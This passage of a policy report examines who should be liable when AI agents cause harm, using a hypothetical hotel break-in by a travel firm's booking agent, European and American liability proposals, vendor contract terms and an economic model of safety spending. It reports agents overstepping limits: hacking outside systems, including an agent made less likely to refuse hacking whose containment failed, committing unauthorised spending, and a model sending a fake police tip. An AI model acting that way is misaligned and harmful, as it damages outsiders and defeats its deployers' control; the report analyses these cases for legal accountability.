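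All three schemes also rely on identifiers that AI agents lack. A reactor has a licence, a tanker is on a register and a car has a number plate, so the victim can find the party that the law has named. Hugging Face needed ten days to learn that the agents in its systems were OpenAI's. A law that channelled liability to the deployer would also have to make agents identifiable, or the hotel might have a valid claim but be unable to find the deployer.

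### Europe's search for the right operator

*Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies*, a 2019 report by an expert group that the European Commission appointed, recommended a general rule of strict liability for technologies that operate among the public and could typically cause significant harm, such as self-driving vehicles and drones. The operator would be liable, defined as the person who both controls the risk of running the technology and benefits from running it.

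The group saw that two parties could meet this definition. The "frontend" operator mainly decides on the use of the technology and benefits from it. In the hotel case, this is the travel firm. The "backend" operator continuously defines the technology's features and provides essential support. This is the provider, if it runs and updates the model itself, and perhaps the hosting operator as well. Strict liability would fall on whichever had more control over the risk. The group reasoned that as a system needs less supervision, the company updating its software may influence it more than the person who switches it on. The group therefore used benefit to help identify who could be strictly liable, and control to choose between them.

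A booking agent would probably not have been dangerous enough for the strict rule. For such systems the group proposed something closer to vicarious liability. A business that used a machine in place of a human helper would be liable for it as for the helper, so the travel firm would be liable for the agent much as for a clerk. The group would compare the machine with a human until machines became better at the job, and after that with comparable technology on the market. This partly avoids Ramakrishnan's worry about measuring agents against clerks who all use the same model, although a flaw shared by every leading model would still look normal.

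The European Parliament turned much of this into a draft regulation, attached to a resolution of October 2020. Operators of high-risk AI systems would be strictly liable, up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property and some other losses, and would have to carry insurance. Operators of other systems would be liable unless they showed that they had taken proper care. They could not avoid liability by arguing that the AI had acted autonomously. California later adopted this idea in AB 316.

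The Parliament's draft would make the two operators jointly and severally liable, so the victim would not have to work out which had more control. The operators would then divide the compensation between themselves in proportion to their control over the risk. This is much better for the hotel than the expert group's rule, which would have drawn it into a dispute about the internal workings of two or three companies before it knew whom to sue. The draft also complicated matters by leaving backend operators under the older product liability rules where those already covered them.

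Gerhard Wagner, a law professor at the Humboldt University of Berlin, thought the Parliament had started with the wrong party. In a 2021 paper on the resolution, he argued that liability should fall mainly on manufacturers because they determine how an autonomous system behaves, while its user has less and less influence over it. If the law targets operators instead, manufacturers face pressure only if operators sue them successfully or pay less for unsafe systems.

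Wagner's criticism is strongest for owners of self-driving cars, who can do little except maintain them. It is weaker for the travel firm, which decides how often to use the agent and for what. But Wagner is right about the design of the model, and the Parliament's "backend operator" would often have been the manufacturer.

The Commission did not adopt operator liability. In 2022 it proposed the AI Liability Directive, which did not decide in advance who would pay. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, once a claimant had shown fault, could in some cases have presumed that the fault caused the AI's harmful output. The hotel would still have had to prove that somebody was careless. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. That left the new Product Liability Directive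 and each country's tort law.

Andrea Bertolini, a law professor at the Sant'Anna School in Pisa, reviewed this history in a July 2025 study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee. He recommended strict liability for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, with a single operator for the victim to sue. The companies would then divide the cost among themselves through contracts, insurance and recourse. In a 2020 study for the committee, he had argued that liability should go to the party best placed to identify, reduce and manage a risk, including by insuring against it. This is close to Calabresi and Hirschoff's cheapest cost avoider, but it gives more weight to the ability to absorb and spread a loss.

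Bertolini's proposal would make claims much simpler for people harmed by high-risk systems. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes screening job applicants but not booking hotel rooms, so the hotel would still be outside the scheme. Such a list suits agents badly because the same agent can do both.

The debate reopened in 2026. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, considers the AI Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents. Several members of the Parliament disagree, including Brando Benifei, Kim van Sparrentak and Axel Voss (who drafted the 2020 resolution). They worry that a company's experiments can harm European businesses that have no clear claim against it, and that the AI Act's fines would not compensate those businesses.

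### Four American bills

American proposals mostly place liability on the developer, which in these bills usually means the model provider. They differ on whether a careful developer should pay and on how to treat everyone else. None of the four had become law by December 2026. The two federal bills and the federal discussion draft will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027, though their sponsors could bring them back.

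The most detailed of them is the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, which Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken express warranty, and strictly liable for a system that was defective and unreasonably dangerous when sold. A claimant alleging a defective design would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative existed. The bill's definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not easily treat a system's ability to break into websites as separate from the product.

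The deployer would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise a court would dismiss the claim against it, provided the developer was in the case and could pay. If the developer was insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, the deployer would be liable in its place and could then seek reimbursement. That gives the travel firm a reason to avoid a cheap model from a company that American courts have no jurisdiction over. The bill would also make terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability unenforceable, possibly including the $100,000 cap in the travel firm's contract.

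The bill has no separate category for hosting operators. An operator that only runs the system for customers would be a deployer, while one that wrote the agent software would probably be a developer, because the bill defines AI systems broadly enough to cover that software too.

The Act would recognise financial injury as harm, which the hotel needs. But the section creating the right to sue gives it to attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. Elsewhere the bill lists individuals and corporations separately, so a court might conclude that a hotel company cannot sue, even though the liability sections are headed "harm to business or consumer". If the sponsors meant to cover businesses, they should say so in that section. The libertarian magazine Reason opposes the approach, and its article *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) predicted that Hawley's bills would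 set back American AI and the economy.

Hawley returned to the subject after the break-ins of 2026, this time with Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator. Their AI Agent Accountability Act is narrower and concerns hacking. In Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Hawley described a plan to make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, with criminal penalties for hacking. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking statute. It would make those who operate an agent liable if they knew that it would recklessly cause damage by hacking, and developers liable if they knew or should have known that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

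For developers, this is closer to ordinary negligence than to the recklessness Hawley described. The provider in the hotel case could hardly deny knowing that its model could hack, since leading companies test for that ability, so the dispute would be over its safeguards. The travel firm, which did not know, would owe nothing. Both rules depend on knowledge and the power to act on it, so this is a control test. The bill's "operator" seems to correspond to Hawley's "user", meaning the deployer. A company that only hosts the agent could argue that it is neither an operator nor a developer.

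The senators announced the bill on 1 October 2026. "Announced" is the word in their press release, carried by Targeted News Service, but Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they had introduced it. The bill has not passed.

Six days later Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The draft would help the hotel more than the other federal proposals would, because an outsider would not have to investigate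 the provider's testing. Press accounts describe only developers' liability, and Trahan had not formally introduced the bill when she released the draft.

### The ARCH Act's two tests

The fourth bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act), is a template for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. No state had enacted it by December 2026. It would declare the development of the most capable models an abnormally dangerous activity, as the common law has long treated blasting with explosives, and make their developers strictly liable for catastrophes. It covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run. A catastrophe means at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage within a year, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

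The ARCH Act justifies strict liability partly because the activity is concentrated in "a small number of commercially benefiting actors", but it assigns liability based on who controls a model's development. It defines a developer as someone who trains a model and has day-to-day managerial authority over its development, and it excludes passive investors and lenders. It also exempts deployers, cloud and hosting companies, resellers and end users, unless they control a developer or a developer controls them. A cloud company could therefore own a large stake in a developer, rent it the computers for training, and profit from both without being liable under the Act.

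This is defensible as policy. The bill's stated purpose is to put the cost on "the parties whose activity creates the risk", and a shareholder with no say over testing cannot make a model safer directly. But the reference to commercial benefit does little to explain who is liable, since plenty of exempt companies also benefit commercially. The developers differ from those companies because they decide what to train and when to release it. In its one-page summary, the Future of Life Institute (2026) describes them as the companies that "train or control" the models, which describes the bill better than the finding does.

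The ARCH Act would do almost the reverse of the nuclear conventions, which protect the supplier and make the plant's operator pay. It would make the supplier pay and protect the companies that run and use the technology. It would also void any contract requiring another company to reimburse a developer for liability under the Act. Developers in the chain would be jointly and severally liable, and could recover from one another according to how much each had contributed to the harm.

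The main weakness is that a careless company downstream escapes liability under the Act. Suppose a start-up downloads a published model, strips out its safeguards and causes a blackout. The start-up is exempt because it has never done a training run of the required size, and the original developer must pay if the catastrophe was reasonably foreseeable and happened within five years of the release. Victims could still sue the start-up under ordinary law, but it may have no money. The Future of Life Institute evidently prefers to make companies think hard before they publish a powerful model, and five years of liability would do that.

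The hotel's loss is far too small for the ARCH Act. Even the 50 break-ins a year in the earlier example would cost only $100 million, a tenth of the threshold, and much of that is not property damage. For smaller harms, the same organisation, the Future of Life Institute, offers the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. Its findings set out the control test explicitly. Developers count as manufacturers because they are "best positioned to prevent harm", with access to the training data, test results and control mechanisms. Distributors, hosting companies and deployers could be jointly liable too, but only if the model was defective and their own conduct was a legally relevant cause of the harm. A court would consider whether a person could realistically have stopped the model in time, so an "approve" button would be a poor defence if nobody had time to read what they were approving.

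### Are new rules needed at all?

The Trump administration wants developers to be liable under existing law. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, consider existing liability laws more effective than new rules. Donald Trump has said that the Justice Department should also step in if models get out of hand.

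There is a reasonable argument for this. Regulators have to guess which precautions will matter, and their rules go out of date. A company facing damages can choose whatever precautions work without waiting for an official to think of them. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, made a related point when he told a Senate subcommittee that the common law is flexible enough for new situations. He thought state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair business practices could both be used against AI companies. But he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, and warned that hacking laws can require proof of intent, a standard legislators wrote for human offenders.

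Gabriel Weil objects that existing law may not deliver what Bessent wants. Agents can do things that would be crimes if a human did them, he told Bloomberg, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The hotel break-in is an example. The travel firm is not vicariously liable for its agent, and the hacking statute probably does not apply because nobody at the three companies intended the break-in. If each company took reasonable care, the hotel cannot recover for negligence either. Ben Hayum, of the Center for a New American Security, says it is unsettled whether AI companies are legally responsible for securing their models against contributing to harm.

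In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. The Hawley and Murphy bill would not obviously cover a similar incident, because a false report is not hacking. The administration's Super Intelligence Force responded by telling companies to report incidents and remedy all harm, with unspecified consequences for those that did not. That is closer to making a new rule than to leaving matters to the courts. Johnson (2026) also finds, in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, that existing law may offer no clear answer.

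The administration's position is also less uniform than Bessent's remark suggests. A light-touch federal framework that The Fulcrum summarised would not hold developers responsible when third parties misuse their tools, and would have Congress avoid open-ended liability. The two positions are compatible if Bessent meant only harm that no user asked for. But many cases fall between misuse and malfunction, such as when a user tells an agent to get the rooms "whatever it takes".

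In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil argued for compulsory insurance and for treating the training and deployment of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, so that strict liability would apply. He also wanted courts to award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, even where nobody had been malicious or reckless. He reasoned that no company could pay for the worst disasters, so the threat of having to pay for them has little effect. Courts could instead charge for that risk when a smaller, related accident happens.

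Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, and a one-in-a-hundred chance each year of causing a smaller accident through the same kind of failure. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $10 million a year. To make the developer bear that cost through damages for the smaller accident, a court would have to add $1 billion to the ordinary damages, because the accident happens only once in a hundred years on average.

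The logic is sound, but the estimate of one in a million would be little better than a guess, and the award would change in proportion to it. American courts would also have to change their approach, since the US Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. Weil's basic point about the gap does not depend on any of this. If Bessent is right that creators should be liable, Congress or the state legislatures will probably have to pass a law saying so, because current law does not clearly make them liable in a case like the hotel's.

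### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | Who pays the victim | Test behind the choice | Standard | Others in the chain | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear conventions | Plant operator | Both, but mainly simplicity and insurance | Strict | Suppliers protected; recourse very limited | In force |
| Oil-spill conventions | Shipowner, then a fund | Control for the owner, benefit for the fund | Strict, with limits | Owner keeps recourse; crew and charterers largely protected | In force |
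| UK self-driving cars | Car's insurer | Neither; ability to pay | No fault needed | Insurer can claim against the manufacturer | Enacted 2018 |
| EU expert group, 2019 | Operator with more control | Both to qualify, control to choose | Strict for the more dangerous technologies | Recourse against others at fault | Recommendation |
| European Parliament, 2020 | Frontend and backend operators jointly | Both to qualify, control to divide the bill | Strict if high-risk, otherwise presumed fault | Recourse by degree of control | Not adopted |
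| AI Liability Directive, 2022 | Whoever was at fault | Neither; fault | Fault, with help on proof | Ordinary national law | Withdrawn |
| Bertolini, 2025 | Single operator | Ability to manage the risk | Strict for high-risk systems | Contract, insurance and recourse | Recommendation |
| AI LEAD Act | Developer | Control over design | Negligence, plus strict liability for defects | Deployer liable for modification or misuse, or as a stand-in; no separate rule for hosts | Introduced 2025, not passed |
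| Hawley and Murphy bill | Developer or deployer | Control and knowledge | Reasonable safeguards for developers; knowledge of the risk for deployers | Position of hosts unclear | Announced October 2026, not passed |
| CLAIM Act | Developer | Not stated in press accounts | Liable even with reasonable care | Press accounts cover developers only | Discussion draft |
| ARCH Act | Developers of the largest models | Benefit in the findings, control in the rules | Strict, for catastrophes only | Hosts, deployers and passive investors exempt | Model bill, not enacted |

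## Who benefits from an agent and who controls it

Most of the schemes in the previous section require someone to work out who benefits from an AI agent or who controls it. For the hotel's $2 million loss, a court would have to do that from three companies' invoices, settings and records.

### What each company can do and how it earns

The table lists the main ways to prevent or stop a break-in and who controls each one when the provider runs the model on its own computers.

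| Lever | Model provider | Hosting operator | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Decides what the model learns to do and avoid | Can sometimes adapt the model further | None |
| Refusals | Sets what the model refuses by default | Can add instructions and filters | Can pick a stricter product |
| Monitoring of use | Sees requests from all its customers | Sees every action the agent takes | Sees results, and logs if it looks |
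| Permissions | Usually none | Decides which tools exist and sets the defaults | Chooses among the options offered |
| Credentials | None | Stores and uses them | Supplies logins and payment cards |
| Logs | Requests and model outputs | Actions and approvals | Its own emails and booking records |
| Shutdown | Can cut off a customer | Can stop an agent or an account | Can stop its own agent |
| Income | Fees that rise with use | The deployer's fees, less what it pays the provider | Commissions, or wages saved |

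Only training and credentials are controlled mainly by one company. All three companies have the right to shut an agent down, but they haven't promised outsiders that they will. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow it to suspend a customer that breaks its usage policy. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud company, can suspend a customer immediately if its use endangers a third party, according to ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms. Neither company has agreed with the hotel to use this power.

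*Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper on the researcher Inyoung Cheong's website, traces the problem to the number of parties that give an agent its instructions. One company trains the model, a host adds system instructions, a developer who builds a product around the model adds prompts, and the user types a request. All four shape what the agent does. Agency law assumes that an agent can be loyal to one principal, but an AI agent has to balance these instructions, because one that obeyed only its user would help the user commit crimes.

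The paper would treat everything an AI agent does as within the scope of its employment, since an agent has no private life outside its work. The company offering the agent, which the paper calls the provider, would then be fully responsible. But the paper's main example is LitAI, an imaginary literary agency that uses AI agents to represent new authors, which this report would call a deployer. The proposal therefore leaves open how LitAI should share the cost with the company that trained its model. The paper also warns against making everyone in the chain liable, because some companies have little practical control over the result.

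### Dividing the loss by benefit

Suppose the travel firm earns $300,000 a year in commission through the agent. It pays the operator $50,000, and the operator pays $20,000 of that to the provider. Before other costs, the firm keeps $250,000 (83.3 per cent), the operator $30,000 (10 per cent) and the provider $20,000 (6.7 per cent). Dividing the $2 million loss in the same proportions would cost the firm about $1.67 million, the operator $200,000 and the provider $133,000.

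The calculation is simple because it ignores costs. The firm pays for staff and advertising, and its owner could reasonably say that the real benefit is profit. Suppose that after costs the firm and the operator each make $10,000 a year from the agent, while the provider spends more on serving and improving the model than it receives. If liability were split by profit, the firm and the operator would owe $1 million each and the provider would owe nothing. If the firm's owner then took an extra $10,000 in salary, the firm's profit would fall to zero and the operator would owe the full $2 million.

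A provider that loses money may still be gaining value, because investors pay for its expected growth. Suppose they value the provider at 30 times its revenue, the operator at 10 times the $30,000 it keeps after paying the provider, and the travel firm at 10 times its profit. The agent then adds $600,000 to the provider's value, $300,000 to the operator's and $100,000 to the firm's. This division is almost the reverse of the original one.

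| Measure of benefit | Travel firm | Operator | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income before other costs | $1.67 million | $200,000 | $133,000 |
| Profit | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| Company value | $200,000 | $600,000 | $1.2 million |

The provider might also benefit from data, since records of thousands of bookings could help it train a better agent. But it may gain little this way from business customers. Anthropic's commercial terms bar it from training models on their content, and OpenAI's May 2025 business contract bars it from using such content to improve its services without the customer's consent. Consumer products have separate terms. Where a provider does keep the data, there is no obvious way to price the data from one firm's bookings.

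These figures are invented, but real cases could raise the same difficulty. Keating argues that it is fair for those who gain from a risk to pay for it, but his argument leaves open which kind of gain to count. The judges in *Cox* avoided the problem because they only had to decide whether the prison benefited from its prisoners' work, not by how much. A court can use benefit to decide that the travel firm belongs among the defendants, but if it also uses benefit to divide $2 million, the shares depend heavily on an accounting choice.

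### Dividing the loss by control

The split by benefit stays the same whatever caused the break-in. Under the control test, the cause matters a great deal.

Suppose first that the operator offered two settings, one that let the agent search and book and another that gave it full use of a computer. An employee of the travel firm chose full use to save time, and the agent used that access to run the attack. The firm would then be the obvious party to pay the $2 million. If full use was the default or the only setting, more of the responsibility would fall on the operator. Choosing a setting once also gives the firm little control over an agent that then runs for weeks.

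A deployer cannot grant an agent permissions it does not have. In March 2026 a federal court provisionally blocked a shopping agent made by Perplexity, an AI company, from logging into its users' Amazon accounts. The court held that the users' permission was not enough without Amazon's, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). Perplexity appealed. The travel firm likewise could not have authorised its agent to touch other guests' reservations, whatever permissions its employee selected.

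Now suppose the firm chose sensible settings, but the operator's software had no rule against changing other people's bookings. The operator should then pay. AWS's press release *New Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Capabilities Power the Next Wave of Agentic AI* describes a control that runs outside the agent's own code and blocks unauthorised actions, so it should work even if the model ignores its instructions. Such controls make it harder for an operator to argue that it could not have prevented the harm. But if an operator supplies the control and leaves its customers to write the rules, a firm that wrote none would share the blame.

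Finally, suppose the permissions and the platform were both reasonable by the standards of the time, and the model broke in because it had learned to treat obstacles as problems to solve. The provider would be the natural one to pay, since neither of the others could have changed what the model had learned.

Real break-ins will rarely fit just one of these descriptions. The hotel break-in needed a model that would attack, a platform that let the attack through and a task that made the attack useful. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes a similar combination in OpenAI's accidental break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had instructed its system to attempt advanced attacks, made it less likely to refuse hacking requests, and relied on containment that failed. The agent took about 17,600 actions over several days without a human directing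 each one. DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, thinks it is a mistake to say that the model "went rogue", because it was still pursuing the objective it had been given.

If three companies had made those decisions, the one that set the task could have blamed the refusals, the one that trained the model could have blamed the containment, and the one that ran the test environment could have blamed the task. The control test would give the court good reasons to hold all three liable, but no formula for dividing liability among them. The court would probably settle on rough percentages, as in the earlier example where the provider was half responsible.

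### Reading the agent's log

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes a way to find out what happened before deciding who pays. A court would look at the specific step that caused the harm and ask four questions of the agent's log:

1. Did a human set an overall objective?
2. Does a chain of subgoals or actions connect that objective to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared abilities and permissions?
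4. Did the agent do something high-risk, such as an irreversible act or one that affects outsiders, without asking for confirmation?

If the agent took an unauthorised step to reach the human's goal, Yao would apply the test for independent contractors. A user who specified only the result would not automatically be liable for the means, and liability would tend to fall on whoever built or deployed the agent without proper limits. If the step had no connection to the goal, Yao calls it autonomous drift and would hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design. Yao compares this to an employee's "frolic", a trip so far from the job that the employer is no longer responsible.

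In one of Yao's examples, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao classes the sponsorship as an unauthorised means, because it served the goal Heyneman had set. Yao's example of drift is a companion chatbot that gradually begins to encourage self-harm, though no instruction led it to.

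The hotel break-in resembles the Davos sponsorship because each step the agent took was a way of getting the rooms the employee had asked for. The travel firm would probably escape most of the liability unless it had knowingly given the agent very broad authority. If the agent had instead used the hotel's servers to mine cryptocurrency, that would be drift. The hotel might reasonably ask why the developer should be strictly liable in the second case while the first leads to an argument about settings, when the same agent could have done the same damage in both.

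The contractor analogy is also incomplete. When a customer is not liable for a plumber's mistake, the victim can sue the plumber, but nobody can sue an agent. Yao instead places liability on the companies that built or equipped the agent, which is a sensible policy but does not follow from the law on contractors. The scheme also groups the "developer, tool provider, or deployer" together, so it may clear the travel firm's employee without settling whether the operator or the provider is liable.

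Yao's proposal is more useful on evidence. It would require agents to ask before taking high-risk actions, and companies to keep tamper-evident records of instructions, actions and approvals. If a company lost its records or recorded only what suited it, a court could infer that the missing evidence was unfavorable to it or make it prove its case. This matters to the hotel because the companies it is suing hold the best evidence about the break-in. *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that companies facing liability may discard logs or split their systems across jurisdictions. Without logs, it says, an outsider cannot tell whether harm came from careless testing, a danger the company knew about, or a deliberate trade-off.

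### Several agents from different companies

Suppose the travel firm's agent runs on one company's software and passes the hotel search to another company's specialist agent, which then calls a third company's agent to make the payment. The first agent picks the others while it works, and no employee of the firm has heard of them.

Srinivasan explains why several familiar rules fit this arrangement badly. Product liability covers companies that supply parts and companies that assemble them, but its rules assume that somebody chose the parts beforehand. An employer's liability depends on who authorised the worker, and nobody at the firm authorised the specialist. A court could hold several companies liable together, but to divide the cost it would need to know what information each agent passed to the next, which most current systems do not record.

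The benefit test works especially badly here. If the firm makes 50,000 bookings a year, its $300,000 comes to $6 a booking. If the specialist's maker receives 5 cents of that, and its agent is the one that breaks into the hotel, dividing liability by income would charge the maker about $17,000 of the $2 million. Under the control test, the first candidate for liability would be the specialist's maker. The second would be the company whose agent chose the specialist, because it could have limited that agent to choosing tested agents.

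Srinivasan recommends a record of every handover between agents, a standard ID that links each agent to a developer, and explicit rules for dividing liability. One possible rule is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it shows otherwise. That would help the hotel, which could probably trace the travel firm's agent more easily than the ones behind it. It would be harsh on a developer whose customer had connected an unsafe specialist agent, but that developer could defend itself by producing its records and the customer's settings.

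### A free model

Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can run it for free. If the operator had built its booking agent on one of these open-weight models, it would keep the whole $50,000 that the travel firm pays. The shares would then be 83.3 per cent for the firm, 16.7 per cent for the operator and nothing for the model's maker, and the operator would owe about $333,000.

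The maker may still have gained from releasing the model for free. A free model can bring it a reputation, new staff or customers for its other products, and can hurt a rival that charges for a similar one, though a university might gain only citations. But these gains do not come from the firm's bookings, and a court would struggle to connect any particular amount to the hotel's loss.

The control test gives a clearer answer. The maker's control ended when it released the weights, and the operator then controlled nearly everything else, including any further training. The operator should therefore pay for failures that monitoring or limits on the agent's actions would have prevented, and the maker should pay only if releasing the model was itself unreasonable. The ARCH Act would go further by making the maker strictly liable for five years after release, but only for foreseeable catastrophes.

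This works less well if there is no operator. The travel firm could download the model and run the agent on a computer in its office. It would then receive all the income and control everything except the original training, so under both tests it would pay for nearly all the harm. Yet it has 30 employees and perhaps nobody who could test a model for a tendency to hack.

### A cloud company that knows nothing

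Suppose the operator rents its computers from a cloud company for $10,000 a year. The cloud company knows that a customer is running software, but not that the software is an agent. If every company in the chain paid in proportion to its income, the cloud company would owe 3.3 per cent of the loss, about $67,000. That would be hard to justify, for the same reason that the firm's landlord should not pay.

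Unlike the landlord, the cloud company can switch off the agent in seconds. But Calabresi and Hirschoff's test requires knowledge as well as power, and before the break-in the cloud company had no reason to look. If the hotel's security staff trace the attack to the cloud company's computers and ask it to act, the company then knows about the danger and can end it, so it would be reasonable to make it liable for harm that happens after it ignores a clear warning. US copyright law treats web hosts in a broadly similar way, since hosts can keep their protection from damages if they promptly remove infringing material once they are told about it.

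A warning would come too late for a ten-minute break-in, but it could have helped in an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which went on for days.

The answer also depends on which service the customer bought. AWS rents out plain computers and also sells a platform made for AI agents, with controls over what they can do. A company that sells such a platform knows its customers are running agents and has designed some of the safeguards. A court should treat it as a hosting operator for that service, even if in the rest of its business it is a landlord that doesn't know what its customers are running.

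### How contracts move the cost

Companies usually settle these questions among themselves in advance. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, neither side owes the other more than the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. This limit also applies to claims for negligence and strict product liability. The terms exclude lost profits, lost data and other indirect losses. Anthropic supplies the service "as is", and the customer must decide where a human should review what the model produces.

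OpenAI's May 2025 agreement has a similar 12-month liability limit, with an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. ConductAtlas found that the version dated January 2026 still had the limit. AWS limits its liability to what the customer paid in 12 months for the service that caused the loss, according to ConductAtlas' *Aggregate liability cap at 12 months fees paid*. ConductAtlas found clauses of this type at 281 of the 343 platforms it tracks.

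All three companies promise, with exceptions, to protect customers against outsiders' claims that the service infringes intellectual property rights. None makes a similar promise for a break-in. If an agent copies a photograph, its provider could therefore have to pay the customer's whole bill, but if an agent shuts down a hotel, the customer could claim at most a year's fees from the provider.

Terms specific to agents put still more responsibility on the customer. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), users of its agent features are "responsible for actions they take", and must set limits, review what the agents do and take responsibility for purchases. AWS customers are responsible for configuring its services properly and for what they allow others to do with them. When AWS added a service for agent payments in May 2026, it made developers solely responsible for safeguards and for monitoring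 transactions, according to ConductAtlas (2026).

Suppose the contracts in the hotel case follow this pattern, and the hotel sues the travel firm and collects $2 million. The firm has paid the operator $50,000 over the past year, so it can recover at most $50,000 and bears at least $1.95 million. It may recover nothing if a court treats its payment to the hotel as an indirect loss. The operator has lost no more than $50,000, so it can claim no more than that from the provider. The result would be the same even if everyone agreed that the provider's training was to blame.

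The hotel could instead sue the provider, which would have to pay the full $2 million if it lost. The 12-month limit would not apply because the hotel never accepted the provider's terms. The provider might then be able to recover the money from its customer under their contract. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement requires customers to cover claims related to applications they build on the service, and the 12-month limit does not apply to that obligation. An operator that had built the booking agent could owe OpenAI the whole $2 million plus legal fees, and might have a similar clause in its contract with the travel firm. Courts often read such clauses narrowly when a company uses them to pass on the cost of its own negligence, so OpenAI might not recover the money. Anthropic's clause is narrower and covers claims about the customer's inputs or about uses that break its rules, though a provider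 might argue that a break-in through a customer's account is such a use.

The operator is in the worst position if its own terms don't match, which A&O Shearman called the "squeezed middle." The ARCH Act would void clauses that make other companies reimburse a developer, but only for catastrophes.

Larger customers can get better terms. The version of OpenAI's agreement that the US government's purchasing agency approved in April 2026 drops the customer's promise to cover claims against OpenAI and removes the liability limit for deaths and injuries caused by the company's negligence. The terms differ partly because federal agencies generally cannot legally agree to open-ended indemnities. Even this version still limits liability for a purely financial loss like the hotel's, unless OpenAI was grossly negligent. A travel firm with 30 employees would normally have to accept the standard terms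 or find another supplier.

Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, a law firm whose analysis PYMNTS reported, expects courts to look critically at a disclaimer by a company that designed the agent or controlled it in practice. It also notes that contracts between businesses do not bind consumers or regulators. Against an outsider such as the hotel, the provider is protected only to the extent that its customers can pay. If the travel firm and the operator went bankrupt owing most of the $2 million, the provider could still owe the hotel the full amount and be unable to collect the reimbursement it was promised.

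## Which rule makes model providers invest in safety

Under model providers' standard terms, somebody else bears most of the cost of a break-in. Whether this makes models less safe depends partly on what customers can do about it. Economists have studied the same question for other kinds of accident since the 1970s, and their reasoning is easiest to follow through an example with two companies and invented numbers.

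### Two companies and one loss

Suppose the provider spends x on safety and the deployer spends y. The expected loss to outsiders, L(x, y), is the chance of a break-in multiplied by the harm it causes, and it falls as either company spends more. The total cost to society is x + y + L(x, y). This total is lowest when each company spends until one more dollar would reduce the expected loss by one dollar.

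But each company considers only its own costs. A provider that bears a share s of the loss has costs of x + sL(x, y), so it stops spending on safety when another dollar would reduce its share of the loss by only a dollar. If s is a quarter, that dollar would still prevent $4 of total loss. The deployer bears the other three quarters and also stops too early, though not by as much. Each company would need to bear the whole loss to spend the right amount, but the two shares cannot add up to more than one.

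For example, suppose the loss from harm is L = 100/x + 100/y, where x is what the provider spends on safety, y is what the other company spends, and all amounts are in millions of dollars. To minimize the total of losses and safety spending, each company should spend $10 million. A provider that bears only a share s of the loss will spend $10√s million.

| Millions of dollars | Provider spends | Deployer spends | Expected loss | Total cost |
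|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for society | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Provider bears 50 per cent | 7.1 | 7.1 | 28.3 | 42.4 |
| Provider bears 6.7 per cent | 2.6 | 9.7 | 49.0 | 61.2 |

In this example, splitting liability evenly costs only about 6 per cent more than the ideal. Giving the provider 6.7 per cent of the liability, its share of the income in the travel firm's case, costs about 50 per cent more.

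Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, analysed free riding among people who produce something together and share the proceeds. Someone who slacks saves all of their own effort but bears only part of the lost output. Holmstrom's remedy is an incentive scheme that does not balance the budget, meaning that the total members receive or pay differs from what they made or lost. For accidents, this would mean making the companies pay more in total than the harm they caused.

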